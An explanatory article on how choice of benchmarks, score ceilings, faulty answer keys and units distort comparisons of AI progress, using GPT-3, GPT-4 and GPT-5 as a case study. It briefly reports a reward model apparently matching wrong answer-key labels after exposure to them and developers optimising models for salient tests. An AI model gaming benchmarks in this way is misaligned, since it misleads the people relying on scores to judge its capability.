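# Selection bias in choosing benchmarks to measure AI progress

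## Benchmarks, score ceilings and selection bias

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Few benchmarks stay useful for long. The best models of one year may fail most of a test that nearly every leading model passes two years later, and the test then no longer helps to rank them. Anyone comparing models released several years apart therefore has to choose which tests to use, and the choice affects the result. Choosing tests on which the older model did badly, or tests that were famous at the time, can make progress look faster or slower than it was. Statisticians call this error selection bias.

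FrontierMath is a good example of how a benchmark works. Expert mathematicians wrote its 338 problems, and a typical one would take a researcher in the right field several hours. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, explains the scoring in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A model may reason at length and run code before it submits an answer. Its score is the fraction of problems it answers correctly, with missing answers counted as wrong.

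On many benchmarks, the usable range of scores is narrower than 0% to 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing about the subject can score 25% on average by guessing. GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, has this 25% floor, but a model can still score below it. Epoch AI recorded scores of 13% to 15% for three models that often gave answers in the wrong format and so received no points for them.

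Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can get. If the answer key is wrong on 10 questions out of 100, a model that answers all 100 correctly will score 90%. An audit of FrontierMath found errors in 42% of its problems, and in June 2026 the benchmark's maintainers corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the same models all scored higher on the new version and that their ranking was similar.

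Older benchmarks have the same problem. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that bad questions and wrong labels accounted for the majority of apparent model errors on most of a set of benchmarks regarded as largely solved. On one, the average number of errors per model fell from 56.2 to 9.9 after cleaning. Such faults persist because benchmark builders rarely revise an answer key after publication, and because later benchmarks reuse earlier questions, errors included, as *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) documents. The same audit found that one high-scoring reward model (a model that grades the answers of other models) agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, against 38% for its peers, as would be expected if its training data had included the answer key. A model that has memorised wrong labels can score higher than one that answers every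 question correctly.

Headroom is the distance between a model's score and the highest score attainable on the benchmark. If 43% of the problems in a test are unanswerable as written, a model that scores 50% has seven points of headroom, although it appears to have fifty. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the highest attainable score that it no longer distinguishes between them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks become saturated within years or even months of release.

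Top models can also have similar scores far below the maximum. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the noise expected from a test of that size. If the gap is within the noise and scores are near the ceiling, the paper classes the benchmark as saturated. If the gap is within the noise but scores are low, it calls this stagnation, because a new kind of model may still clearly outscore the others.

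### The score curve

Between the floor and the ceiling, scores do not rise in step with capability. Ho and colleagues describe the relation with an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale, and α is the slope of the curve. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

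When C equals D, the expression in the bracket is zero, and σ(0) = 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. A benchmark's difficulty is therefore the capability at which a model would score 50%. If α is 1 and capability rises above that point one unit at a time, the score goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The first unit adds 23 percentage points and the fourth adds three. Below the midpoint the curve mirrors this, with a long flat stretch near zero.

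The score s rises with capability at a rate of α × s × (1 − s). This rate is highest at a score of 50%, where it is 0.25α, and is less than 0.05α at 95%.

An example with two invented models shows how this affects comparisons across years. The earlier model has a capability of 2 and the later model a capability of 4, so the leap, meaning the true difference in capability, is two units. Three benchmarks with the same slope (α = 1) would measure the leap as follows.

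| Benchmark | Difficulty (D) | Earlier model's score | Later model's score | Percentage-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 95% | 99% | 4 |
| Middling | 3 | 27% | 73% | 46 |
| Hard | 7 | 1% | 5% | 4 |

Every row compares the same two models, with the same improvement in capability between them. Only the difficulty of the test changes, yet the percentage-point gain (the later model's score minus the earlier model's) varies by a factor of more than ten. A writer who had only the medium-difficulty benchmark would report a dramatic improvement, while one who had only the hard benchmark might report that the later model had barely improved.

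Equal gains in score can also represent unequal gains in capability. The formula can be rearranged as C − D = ln(s/(1 − s))/α. A rise from 50% to 55% therefore requires about 0.20/α units of capability, while a rise from 90% to 95% requires about 0.75/α, nearly four times as much. Epoch AI acknowledges this in the notes to its comparison of OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, saying that the rise from 90% to 95% is arguably more significant even though both are gains of five percentage points.

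The slope α depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, models become able to solve most of them at about the same level of capability, and the curve is steep. Such a benchmark can detect small differences between models over a narrow range of capability, and then it saturates. A benchmark with a wide mix of tasks has a shallower curve and can distinguish models over a wider range, but its score rises less with each improvement. Near either end of any curve, models with very different capabilities get almost the same score. For this reason, Epoch AI calculates a model's capability in a subject only if the model has scored between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in it.

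The basic curve runs from 0% to 100%, so Epoch AI rescales real scores so that random guessing (the floor) counts as zero and the highest attainable score (the ceiling) counts as one. The adjusted score is (raw score − floor)/(ceiling − floor). A raw 62.5% on a four-option test becomes 50%. For the main part of the old FrontierMath, Epoch AI uses an error rate of 43%, which puts the ceiling at 57%, so a raw 50% becomes 88%. This adjustment moves a model from the steep middle of the curve to the start of its flat top.

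One weakness of the formula, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge, is that it reduces capability to a single number. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the curve predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several of them did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. So even a benchmark of ideal difficulty may overstate a model's general capability because of the subject it tests. The single number is still a useful simplification, and researchers can estimate it from published results when enough models have taken several of the same benchmarks.

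### Selection bias and regression to the mean

Selection bias is error caused by choosing cases in a way that is connected with the result. *Maths in a minute* (2026), an explainer from the University of Cambridge mathematics magazine *Plus*, gives the example of a voluntary survey on whether people like filling in surveys. People who dislike surveys throw the form away, so nearly all the replies come from people who like them. The result would be biased even if every reply were honest, and posting ten times as many forms would not help because the extra replies would lean the same way.

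A set of benchmark scores can mislead in the same way even if every score is correct. The crudest case would be a list of the tests on which a later model improved most, presented as a measure of its general improvement. Usually the link between selection and gains is less direct. As the table above shows, the gain on a benchmark depends heavily on how difficult it is for the two models. If difficulty also affects which benchmarks people pick, their choice is connected to the gains, even if no one looked at the gains beforehand.

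Another complication is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme measurement to be less extreme when measured again. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) illustrate it with two examinations in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*. Students with extremely high midterm marks will, on average, get less extreme marks in the final even if their ability hasn't changed, because their first marks depended partly on temporary circumstances that are unlikely to be so favourable twice. Likewise, the lowest marks tend to rise even if nobody has learned anything. Benchmark scores also depend partly on temporary factors, such as the answer format, so a person who collects a model's worst results will include some on which it was merely unlucky.

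### Scores, capability and perception

Discussions of AI progress often conflate how much scores rose, how much capability rose and how much progress people perceived. Each of these needs different evidence.

The rise in scores can be calculated by subtraction, without a theory of what the test measures, but strictly it holds only for the tasks in the test. Extending it to similar tasks requires an inference. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because an estimate of generalized accuracy has to account for the chance selection of questions for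 the test.

A leap is a rise in capability, which nobody observes directly. Scores are evidence of it, but they also change for other reasons. They depend on where models sit on the curve relating capability to score, and they can rise when someone repairs the test, as happened with FrontierMath. Epoch AI warns that developers can also optimise their models for particular benchmarks, which leads to overestimates of the models' general capabilities. A test may also cover only part of the ability it stands for. Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* points out that passing an exam is only a small part of what doctors do. Roughly half of benchmarks test abstract qualities such as "reasoning" without a clear, uncontested definition, according to Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*.

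Perceived progress, meaning how much AI seems to have improved to people who follow the results that get attention, depends on which results reach them. Selected examples can be very persuasive. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people five start-ups that had each reached a valuation of over a billion dollars. For each company, one group saw a founder who had dropped out of college and another saw a founder who had graduated. Participants then bet, with a dollar at stake, on whether a dropout or a graduate drawn from a representative database was more likely to have founded such a company. Those who had seen the dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout, even though the analysis included only people who had acknowledged beforehand that the examples were one-sided. The figure does not carry over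 to AI because the experiment was about companies, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a caveat under a chart of selected benchmarks will undo the impression the chart makes.

A choice of benchmarks can therefore suit one of these questions and mislead on another. For its GPT comparison, Epoch AI looked for widely cited benchmarks on which the earlier model had struggled, to capture what it called "perceived progress". Choosing well-known benchmarks makes sense for that purpose, since people form their impressions from the results they hear about. It doesn't particularly help in estimating the leap, and requiring that the earlier model struggled risks biasing the estimate, because the choice of tests then depends on one of the two scores used to calculate the leap. Drawing tests at random from a long list of obscure ones would avoid that risk, provided enough of them were of suitable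 difficulty, but it would be a poor measure of the progress the public had noticed.

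## Four comparisons of GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5

OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Many people expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and within days they were arguing about whether it had. New Scientist reported that GPT-5's modest gains suggested AI progress was slowing, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

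Whether the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger than the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 depends on the measurement. On two older benchmarks, the first leap was much larger. Epoch AI used benchmarks that were prominent in each period and found that both leaps were major. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models carry out tasks on their own, first published figures in which the second leap was slightly smaller than the first, but in its revised figures the second was larger. The second leap was also larger on a scale that Ho and colleagues built from dozens of benchmarks.

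### Gains on two older benchmarks

Alex Wilkins wrote in New Scientist that, on many benchmarks, GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4's over GPT-3. When the newsletter Obsolete asked which benchmarks, Wilkins named two but acknowledged that it is hard to compare models released years apart. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* gives the scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the three models scored 0%, 67% and 93.4%.

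The scores are undisputed, but GPT-4 had left room for a gain of only 14 points on MMLU and 33 on HumanEval. GPT-5 therefore could not have matched GPT-4's gains of 42 points on MMLU and 67 on HumanEval, however capable it was. Obsolete made this objection, which rules out using the raw gains as evidence of a slowdown.

The comparison on HumanEval even reverses if one measures the percentage fall in the failure rate. GPT-4 cut the failure rate from 100% to 33%, a fall of 67%, while GPT-5 cut it from 33% to 6.6%, a fall of 80%.

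On MMLU, the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is still larger than the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 after a correction for headroom, but it is unclear by how much. Suppose GPT-5 scored 93%, the score Epoch AI reports for OpenAI's slightly earlier model o3. Adjusting for the 25% that guessing would earn and applying the S-shaped score curve makes the second leap about 0.3 times the size of the first. If faulty questions limited the attainable score to 95%, an illustrative assumption, the ratio would be nearly 0.6. Close to the ceiling, a few faulty questions can change the estimate as much as a real difference between models.

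In reply, Obsolete pointed to harder tests. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, GPT-4 Turbo (a version of GPT-4 from late 2023) solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 9.3%, while OpenAI reported nearly 97% for GPT-5 Pro, a more powerful version of GPT-5, working without tools.

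These results show that GPT-5 could do a great deal that its predecessors could not, but they do not show that it improved on GPT-4 by more than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. SWE-bench Verified is too hard a test to measure the earlier improvement. GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.8%, and GPT-3 could not have scored below zero, so the gain between them was at most 2.8 points. Anyone who relied on this test alone would conclude that GPT-4 had barely improved on GPT-3. MMLU has the opposite defect, because its scores have too little room at the top to measure the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

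Few tests could measure both GPT-4 and GPT-5. Obsolete's writer looked for GPT-4's scores on the eight main benchmarks in a recent composite index and found only one, which was for a later version of the model.

### Benchmarks prominent in each period

Epoch AI dealt with this problem by using different tests to compare GPT-3 with GPT-4 and GPT-4 with GPT-5. For each comparison, it chose tests that were widely cited at the time and that the earlier model had struggled with. It took scores from its own database and filled the gaps from model announcements and leaderboards. It concluded that both GPT-4 and GPT-5 had brought dramatic improvements.

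The tests for the second leap included GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and Mock AIME 24-25. MATH Level 5 is the hardest tier of a large collection of competition mathematics problems, and Mock AIME 24-25 imitates an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, a page of test results for the model, lists 86% on GPQA Diamond and 91% on the mock competition. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities over past year* lists 49% on GPQA Diamond for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-5 therefore scored 37 percentage points higher than a model released well over a year after GPT-4.

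Epoch AI could not get results on these three tests for the GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023. It used the June 2023 update instead for GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, and for the mock competition it used GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, a more substantial update. It called the resulting gains a "loose lower bound". If an update was better than the original GPT-4, measuring from the update understates GPT-5's total gain.

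That reasoning holds only if the updates were better than the original. The April 2024 version probably was, but the June 2023 version may not have been. It later scored 121.9 on Epoch AI's own capability index, against 125.8 for the original. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the June version may have been just as good, but the lower bound is less certain on the two tests where Epoch AI used the June version.

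A bigger difficulty is that the two leaps have no test in common. Epoch AI measured each gain in raw percentage points, which are not comparable between benchmarks with different slopes. A rise from 10% to 90% requires 4.4 units of capability on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and 2.2 on one with a slope of 2, but both are 80-point gains. Since no model can gain more than 100 points, two leaps of very different sizes can look equally large when the earlier model scores near the bottom of each test and the later one near the top.

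Choosing tests that the earlier model had struggled with also tends to inflate both gains, though not necessarily by the same amount. Epoch AI called its own approach naive. It said it had tried to be unbiased, but that comparing progress across several benchmarks was subjective without a far more thorough statistical analysis, and that it planned further work to make the results more objective. Its comparison is good evidence against the claim that GPT-5 barely improved on GPT-4, but it cannot show which leap was larger.

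### Time horizons, before and after a revision

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's tasks range from a few seconds to many hours, so all three models can be compared on this one measure. In METR's original estimates, GPT-3's horizon was about 9 seconds, GPT-4's a little over 5 minutes and GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. Alongside its benchmark comparison, Epoch AI cited a 36-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and a 25-fold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

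METR found that horizons grew exponentially, so doublings are a natural unit for comparing the leaps. The 36-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 5.2 doublings (log₂ 36), and the 25-fold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 4.6, or about a tenth fewer. GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, so the horizon doubled about every 6.6 months in the first period and every 6.2 months in the second.

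Neither difference is large enough to trust. The first leap ends at GPT-4's horizon and the second starts there, so any error in that horizon makes one leap look larger and the other smaller. The two leaps would be equal, in doublings, if GPT-4's horizon were 4.5 minutes. METR estimated 5.4 minutes, and 4.5 is within its confidence interval of roughly 2.5 to 10 minutes.

METR then revised its estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), using a set of tasks that had grown from 170 to 228. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. METR did not retest GPT-3 because that would have required substantial changes to the software that lets the model use tools. If GPT-3's old figure of 9 seconds is kept, the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 becomes about 23-fold (4.5 doublings), and the increase from GPT-4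 to GPT-5 about 61-fold (5.9 doublings). On these figures, the horizon doubled every 7.5 months in the first period and every 4.9 months in the second.

The revision reversed the ranking of the two leaps, although the models had not changed. METR attributes the changed estimates mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It had also moved to different testing software, but that can't explain the fall in GPT-4's estimate, because METR ran the new tasks for GPT-4 on the old software. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the task set without rigid selection criteria.

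In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. Epoch AI now lists GPT-5's horizon as 203 minutes. With that figure, the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would be the larger again only if GPT-4's horizon were above 5.5 minutes. The January estimate for GPT-4 was 3.5 minutes, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.9, so the current figures favour the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 but don't settle which was larger.

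The tasks also cover a limited kind of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a computer can score them. A model whose developers had concentrated on programming would show a larger gain on these tasks than on a broader set of tests.

### A scale built from many benchmarks

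Ho and colleagues covered more subjects by stitching benchmarks together. Stitching means estimating model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale from models that took several of the same benchmarks. The main analysis in their paper starts in 2023, but an appendix extends it to earlier models and gives these estimates:

| Model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 (standing for GPT-3) | 1.01 |
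| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.62 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 1.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.08 |
| o1 | 2.26 |
| o3 | 2.48 |
| GPT-5 | 2.61 |

The first leap is 0.61 units and the second is 0.99, about 1.6 times as large. Ho and colleagues describe the second as "a little less than twice" the first. They also warn that the estimates for early models are especially unreliable because their data contain only a handful of models from 2019 to 2023.

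Another problem is that text-davinci-001, the model that stands for GPT-3, is a later version of the one that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, which the original could barely do, according to Obsolete. The first leap therefore leaves out any capability that this training added. The two leaps would be equal if the original GPT-3 had a capability of 0.63, or 0.38 below text-davinci-001. The most capable models improved by about 0.42 units a year over the longer period that the appendix covers, so 0.38 is less than a year of typical progress. OpenAI took longer than that to get from GPT-3 to its instruction-trained successors, although it is uncertain how much of the typical progress came from this kind of training.

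The substitute model also makes it harder to compare the speed of progress. Epoch AI dates InstructGPT, the family of instruction-trained GPT-3 models, to January 2022, less than 14 months before GPT-4. If we count from that date, the 0.61-unit gain to GPT-4 came at about 0.54 units a year and the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at 0.41, so progress appears to have slowed. If we count from GPT-3's release in May 2020, the first rate falls to 0.22 units a year, and progress appears to have nearly doubled in speed. The second calculation combines one model's capability with another's release date, so it is not a safe basis for a growth rate.

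A later version of the scale gives a smaller difference between the leaps. Epoch AI uses the same method for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 has 150 points by definition. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, a study of long-run trends, relaxed the usual rules to include models from before 2023 with as few as three benchmark scores. It gave the largest InstructGPT model 104.6 points and GPT-4 125.8. The leap from InstructGPT to GPT-4 is then about 21 points and the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 24, which is only 14% larger.

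As with the time horizons, the result depends heavily on the middle model, GPT-4. The leaps would be equal if its score were 127.3, which is within its confidence interval of 114.6 to 132.7. The interval for InstructGPT is wider, from 80 to 112. Epoch AI advises caution with all its estimates for models from before 2023.

### Separating the benchmark from the unit

The figures below come from the comparisons above. Each row uses the original GPT-3 or its nearest substitute.

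| Measure | Unit | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | percentage points | 42 | a few |
| HumanEval | percentage points | 67 | 26 |
| HumanEval | fall in failure rate | 67% | 80% |
| SWE-bench Verified | percentage points | at most 3 | 62 |
| Time horizon, original tasks | minutes added | 5 | 132 |
| Time horizon, original tasks | doublings | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Time horizon, January 2026 tasks | doublings | 4.5 | 5.9 |
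| Ho and colleagues' scale | capability units | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| ECI | index points | 21 | 24 |

Some of the disagreement about which model was the bigger advance comes only from the choice of unit. The two HumanEval rows use the same scores, but counting failures instead of successes changes which leap is larger. The effect is more extreme for the original time horizons. GPT-4's horizon was about 5 minutes longer than GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 132 minutes longer than GPT-4's, so the second leap is 25 times as large in minutes but smaller in doublings.

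Benchmarks can give different results even when the unit is the same. In percentage points, nearly all the progress on MMLU came with GPT-4, while nearly all the progress on SWE-bench Verified came with GPT-5, because SWE-bench Verified is much harder. When METR revised its time horizons, it kept the unit and most of the tasks, but the tasks it added and repaired were enough to change which of the two gains was larger.

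The gap between METR's original figures and the scale of Ho and colleagues looks at first like another difference of unit, but most of it has a different source. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts a capability C on their scale into a time horizon in minutes:

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

It gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 one of about 156 minutes, both fairly close to METR's estimates. For text-davinci-001 it gives 26 seconds, nearly three times METR's 9 seconds for GPT-3, though METR tested a different version of GPT-3, davinci-002.

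The formula also converts horizons into capabilities. A horizon of 9 seconds corresponds to a capability of 0.73, which would make the first leap 0.89 units, close to the second leap's 0.99. This calculation is rough, because the formula does not fit perfectly and GPT-3 lies below the range of models used to derive it. But it suggests that a good part of the second leap's apparent advantage comes from the model used in place of GPT-3.

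No choice of unit is neutral. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the intervals on such a scale depend on modelling assumptions, much as they do for IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same as that from 115 to 130. If that is right, a claim that one leap was 14% or 60% larger than another has no exact meaning outside the statistical model that produced the figure.

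On the measures that can register both leaps, whether in doublings, capability units or index points, the larger leap is less than twice the smaller. The uncertainty around GPT-4 alone is usually enough to change which leap is larger. This is evidence against a sharp slowdown between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but it does not establish that GPT-5 was the greater advance.

### The models released in between

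If GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 about as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3, the disappointment needs another explanation. Ho and colleagues suggest that people had already seen much of the improvement, because many more notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article from the day of the launch, lists GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 among OpenAI's releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and describes a shift from "giant leaps to incremental gains" across the industry.

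The capability estimates fit this explanation well. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 was only 0.13 units better than o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. Someone who had been using o3 had already seen nearly seven-eighths of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. In METR's original estimates, GPT-5's time horizon was 1.5 times o3's, whereas GPT-4's was about nine times that of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The last step before GPT-5 was therefore much smaller than the last step before GPT-4, even though the full improvements from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 were similar.

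Competition made the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 look even smaller. When GPT-4 came out, no rival was close. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*, it led the ECI for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. When GPT-5 came out, several other models were nearly as strong. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, noted that it scored about the same as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok on GPQA and did not beat Grok 4 on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. These comparisons were fair for someone choosing a model that month, but they were of little use for measuring how much GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4. Obsolete argued that critics were comparing GPT-5 with rivals a few months old, while remembering how GPT-4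 compared with much older technology.

OpenAI's choice of names also determined which models were compared. The newsletter Understanding AI argued that OpenAI should probably have called o1 GPT-5, because o1 brought a dramatic improvement. Ho and colleagues put o1 0.64 units above GPT-4, slightly more than the 0.61 between text-davinci-001 and GPT-4. If OpenAI had done so, GPT-5 would have matched the previous gain on this scale by December 2024, which might have prevented much of the argument.

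Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* accepts that GPT-5 was not a big leap forward, but instead attributes this to OpenAI's decision not to scale up. It quotes Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5, as saying that each generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much computation in pretraining (the main stage of training) as the one before, but that GPT-5 did not. Similarly, Epoch AI roughly estimates that training computation rose nearly 70-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but only about threefold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. However, better training methods can raise capability without more computation, and the estimates above suggest that they did. The small increase in computation therefore does not show that the leap in capability was small.

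These figures describe the models, not people's reactions, so they can't prove why people were disappointed. Obsolete also blamed technical faults at the launch and OpenAI's sudden withdrawal of its older models, which OpenAI soon reversed. Obsolete added that the largest recent advances had been in areas such as mathematics and programming, where non-experts could hardly see them.

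## How benchmarks become salient

A benchmark is salient if the AI community widely cites and discusses it in a given period. To apply this definition, a researcher has to decide whose attention counts, over what period, and how to measure it. For its GPT comparison, Epoch AI looked at the AI community between consecutive GPT releases but set no citation threshold. Salience is also separate from quality, since a benchmark can be widely cited even if its answer key has many errors.

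Benchmarks often become salient partly by accident. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, trace the pattern to the 1960s, when researchers at Bell Labs collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people. One of the researchers, Highleyman, offered to post copies to anyone who paid for reproduction, and warned that the set was incomplete and should serve only as a temporary standard. Other laboratories adopted it anyway because it was available and let them compare methods. One method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy recognised only 19.6% of the characters in the shared set.

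Something similar happens today, according to Orr and Kang. A team picks a dataset because it is convenient, the team's model succeeds, and later teams have to use the same dataset to show that their models are better. Researchers who build an improved test often still have to report results on the old one.

### Citations, announcements and leaderboards

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), a study of safety benchmarks, points out that nobody keeps a central record of which benchmarks researchers use. It relies instead on citations and on GitHub stars, which programmers use to bookmark shared code. It uses both totals and daily averages since release, which can rank benchmarks differently. For example, a five-year-old benchmark with 5,000 citations would have a higher total than a six-month-old one with 900, but a lower daily average (fewer than three citations, against nearly five).

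Citations are an imperfect guide to influence. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) notes that they also depend on a paper's age, where it appeared, the size of its field and research fashion. Citations also take time to accumulate. When OpenAI announced GPT-5, it highlighted a score of 96.7% on part of τ²-bench, a test of how well models use software tools that was only two months old. Readers of the announcement heard about the benchmark before many papers could have cited it.

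Announcements show which benchmarks developers want the public to see, but the benchmarks a survey finds depend on which documents it covers. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) read the press releases and blog posts that introduced models in 2025 and found no benchmarks of bias or safety. Yet *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists BBQ, a test of social bias, among the benchmarks in the August 2025 release of GPT-5. The two papers probably differ because Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the technical documents in which developers usually report such tests.

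Leaderboards reflect the choices of the people who run them. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested models on five benchmarks from the 2024 version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models that anyone can download. Three of the five, or close variants of them, are among the fifteen most popular benchmarks in the 2025 announcements, but BBH and MuSR are not. Leaderboards can also become outdated. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) observed that AI companies love to list SWE-bench in their releases, but that its official leaderboard is rarely updated.

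A benchmark's place on a leaderboard does not show that anyone consults it. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) comes closer to measuring attention by interviewing computer scientists. The interviewers asked them for a specific occasion when a leaderboard had influenced a research decision, and whether they had ever cited a ranking to justify choosing a model. However, few people can answer such questions reliably about 2021.

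### What developers highlighted in 2025

Baack and colleagues studied eleven prominent developers, seven from the United States or Europe and four from China. They went through the main announcement of each of 139 model releases and recorded every benchmark it mentioned, 231 in all. They then ranked the benchmarks with a popularity score, the geometric mean of two counts:

popularity = √(number of developers × number of releases)

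A benchmark that one developer highlighted in 20 releases scores √20, or about 4.5. One that six developers highlighted in a total of 12 releases scores √72, or about 8.5. The formula stops a company that releases many models from dominating the ranking. It doesn't account for how many people read each announcement, and a passing mention counts as much as the opening chart.

| Benchmark | Subject | Overall rank | Rank among Western developers | Rank among Chinese developers |
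|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | natural sciences | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | many academic subjects | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| MMMU | many subjects, with images | 6 | 2 | 30 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real software | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 8 | 8 | 6 |
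| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many subjects | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| MMLU | many academic subjects | 10 | 14 | 8 |

Few benchmarks were widely used. Most (146, or 63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 appeared in only one release. Even AIME 2025 appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. The rankings also differed by region, with MMMU second among Western developers and thirtieth among Chinese ones.

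Many of the top-ranked benchmarks test mathematics. Baack and colleagues put ten of the top fifteen in this category, a generous count that includes GPQA Diamond, a science test. Four of the fifteen test only mathematics. Mathematics questions also make up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam. The subject is popular partly because annual competitions provide new problems with agreed answers. If models have improved faster in mathematics than in most other subjects, an average over salient benchmarks will overstate their general improvement.

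Developers kept using Humanity's Last Exam after critics found errors in it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the test's mentions in announcements came after that report. Baack and colleagues conclude that criticism has little effect on a benchmark's popularity.

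That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The test came out in January 2025, and mentions of any new benchmark that was catching on would grow over the rest of the year. They might have grown faster without the report. Chemistry, biology and medicine also make up only about 18% of the questions, so an error rate of 29% in those subjects would affect roughly 5% of the whole test. A developer could reasonably tolerate that while models were still far from the top score.

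The study covers a single year, so it can't show whether the benchmarks that were salient between GPT-3 and GPT-4 leaned the same way. One author assigned the subject categories, though the others reviewed them. The ranking describes what eleven companies chose to highlight, which may differ from what the wider AI community discussed.

### Training for the test

Once a benchmark is salient, a high score on it is worth money. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that AI companies use coding scores to promote their models and that customers use those scores to decide what to buy. Developers therefore have good reason to prepare their models for the tests that get attention.

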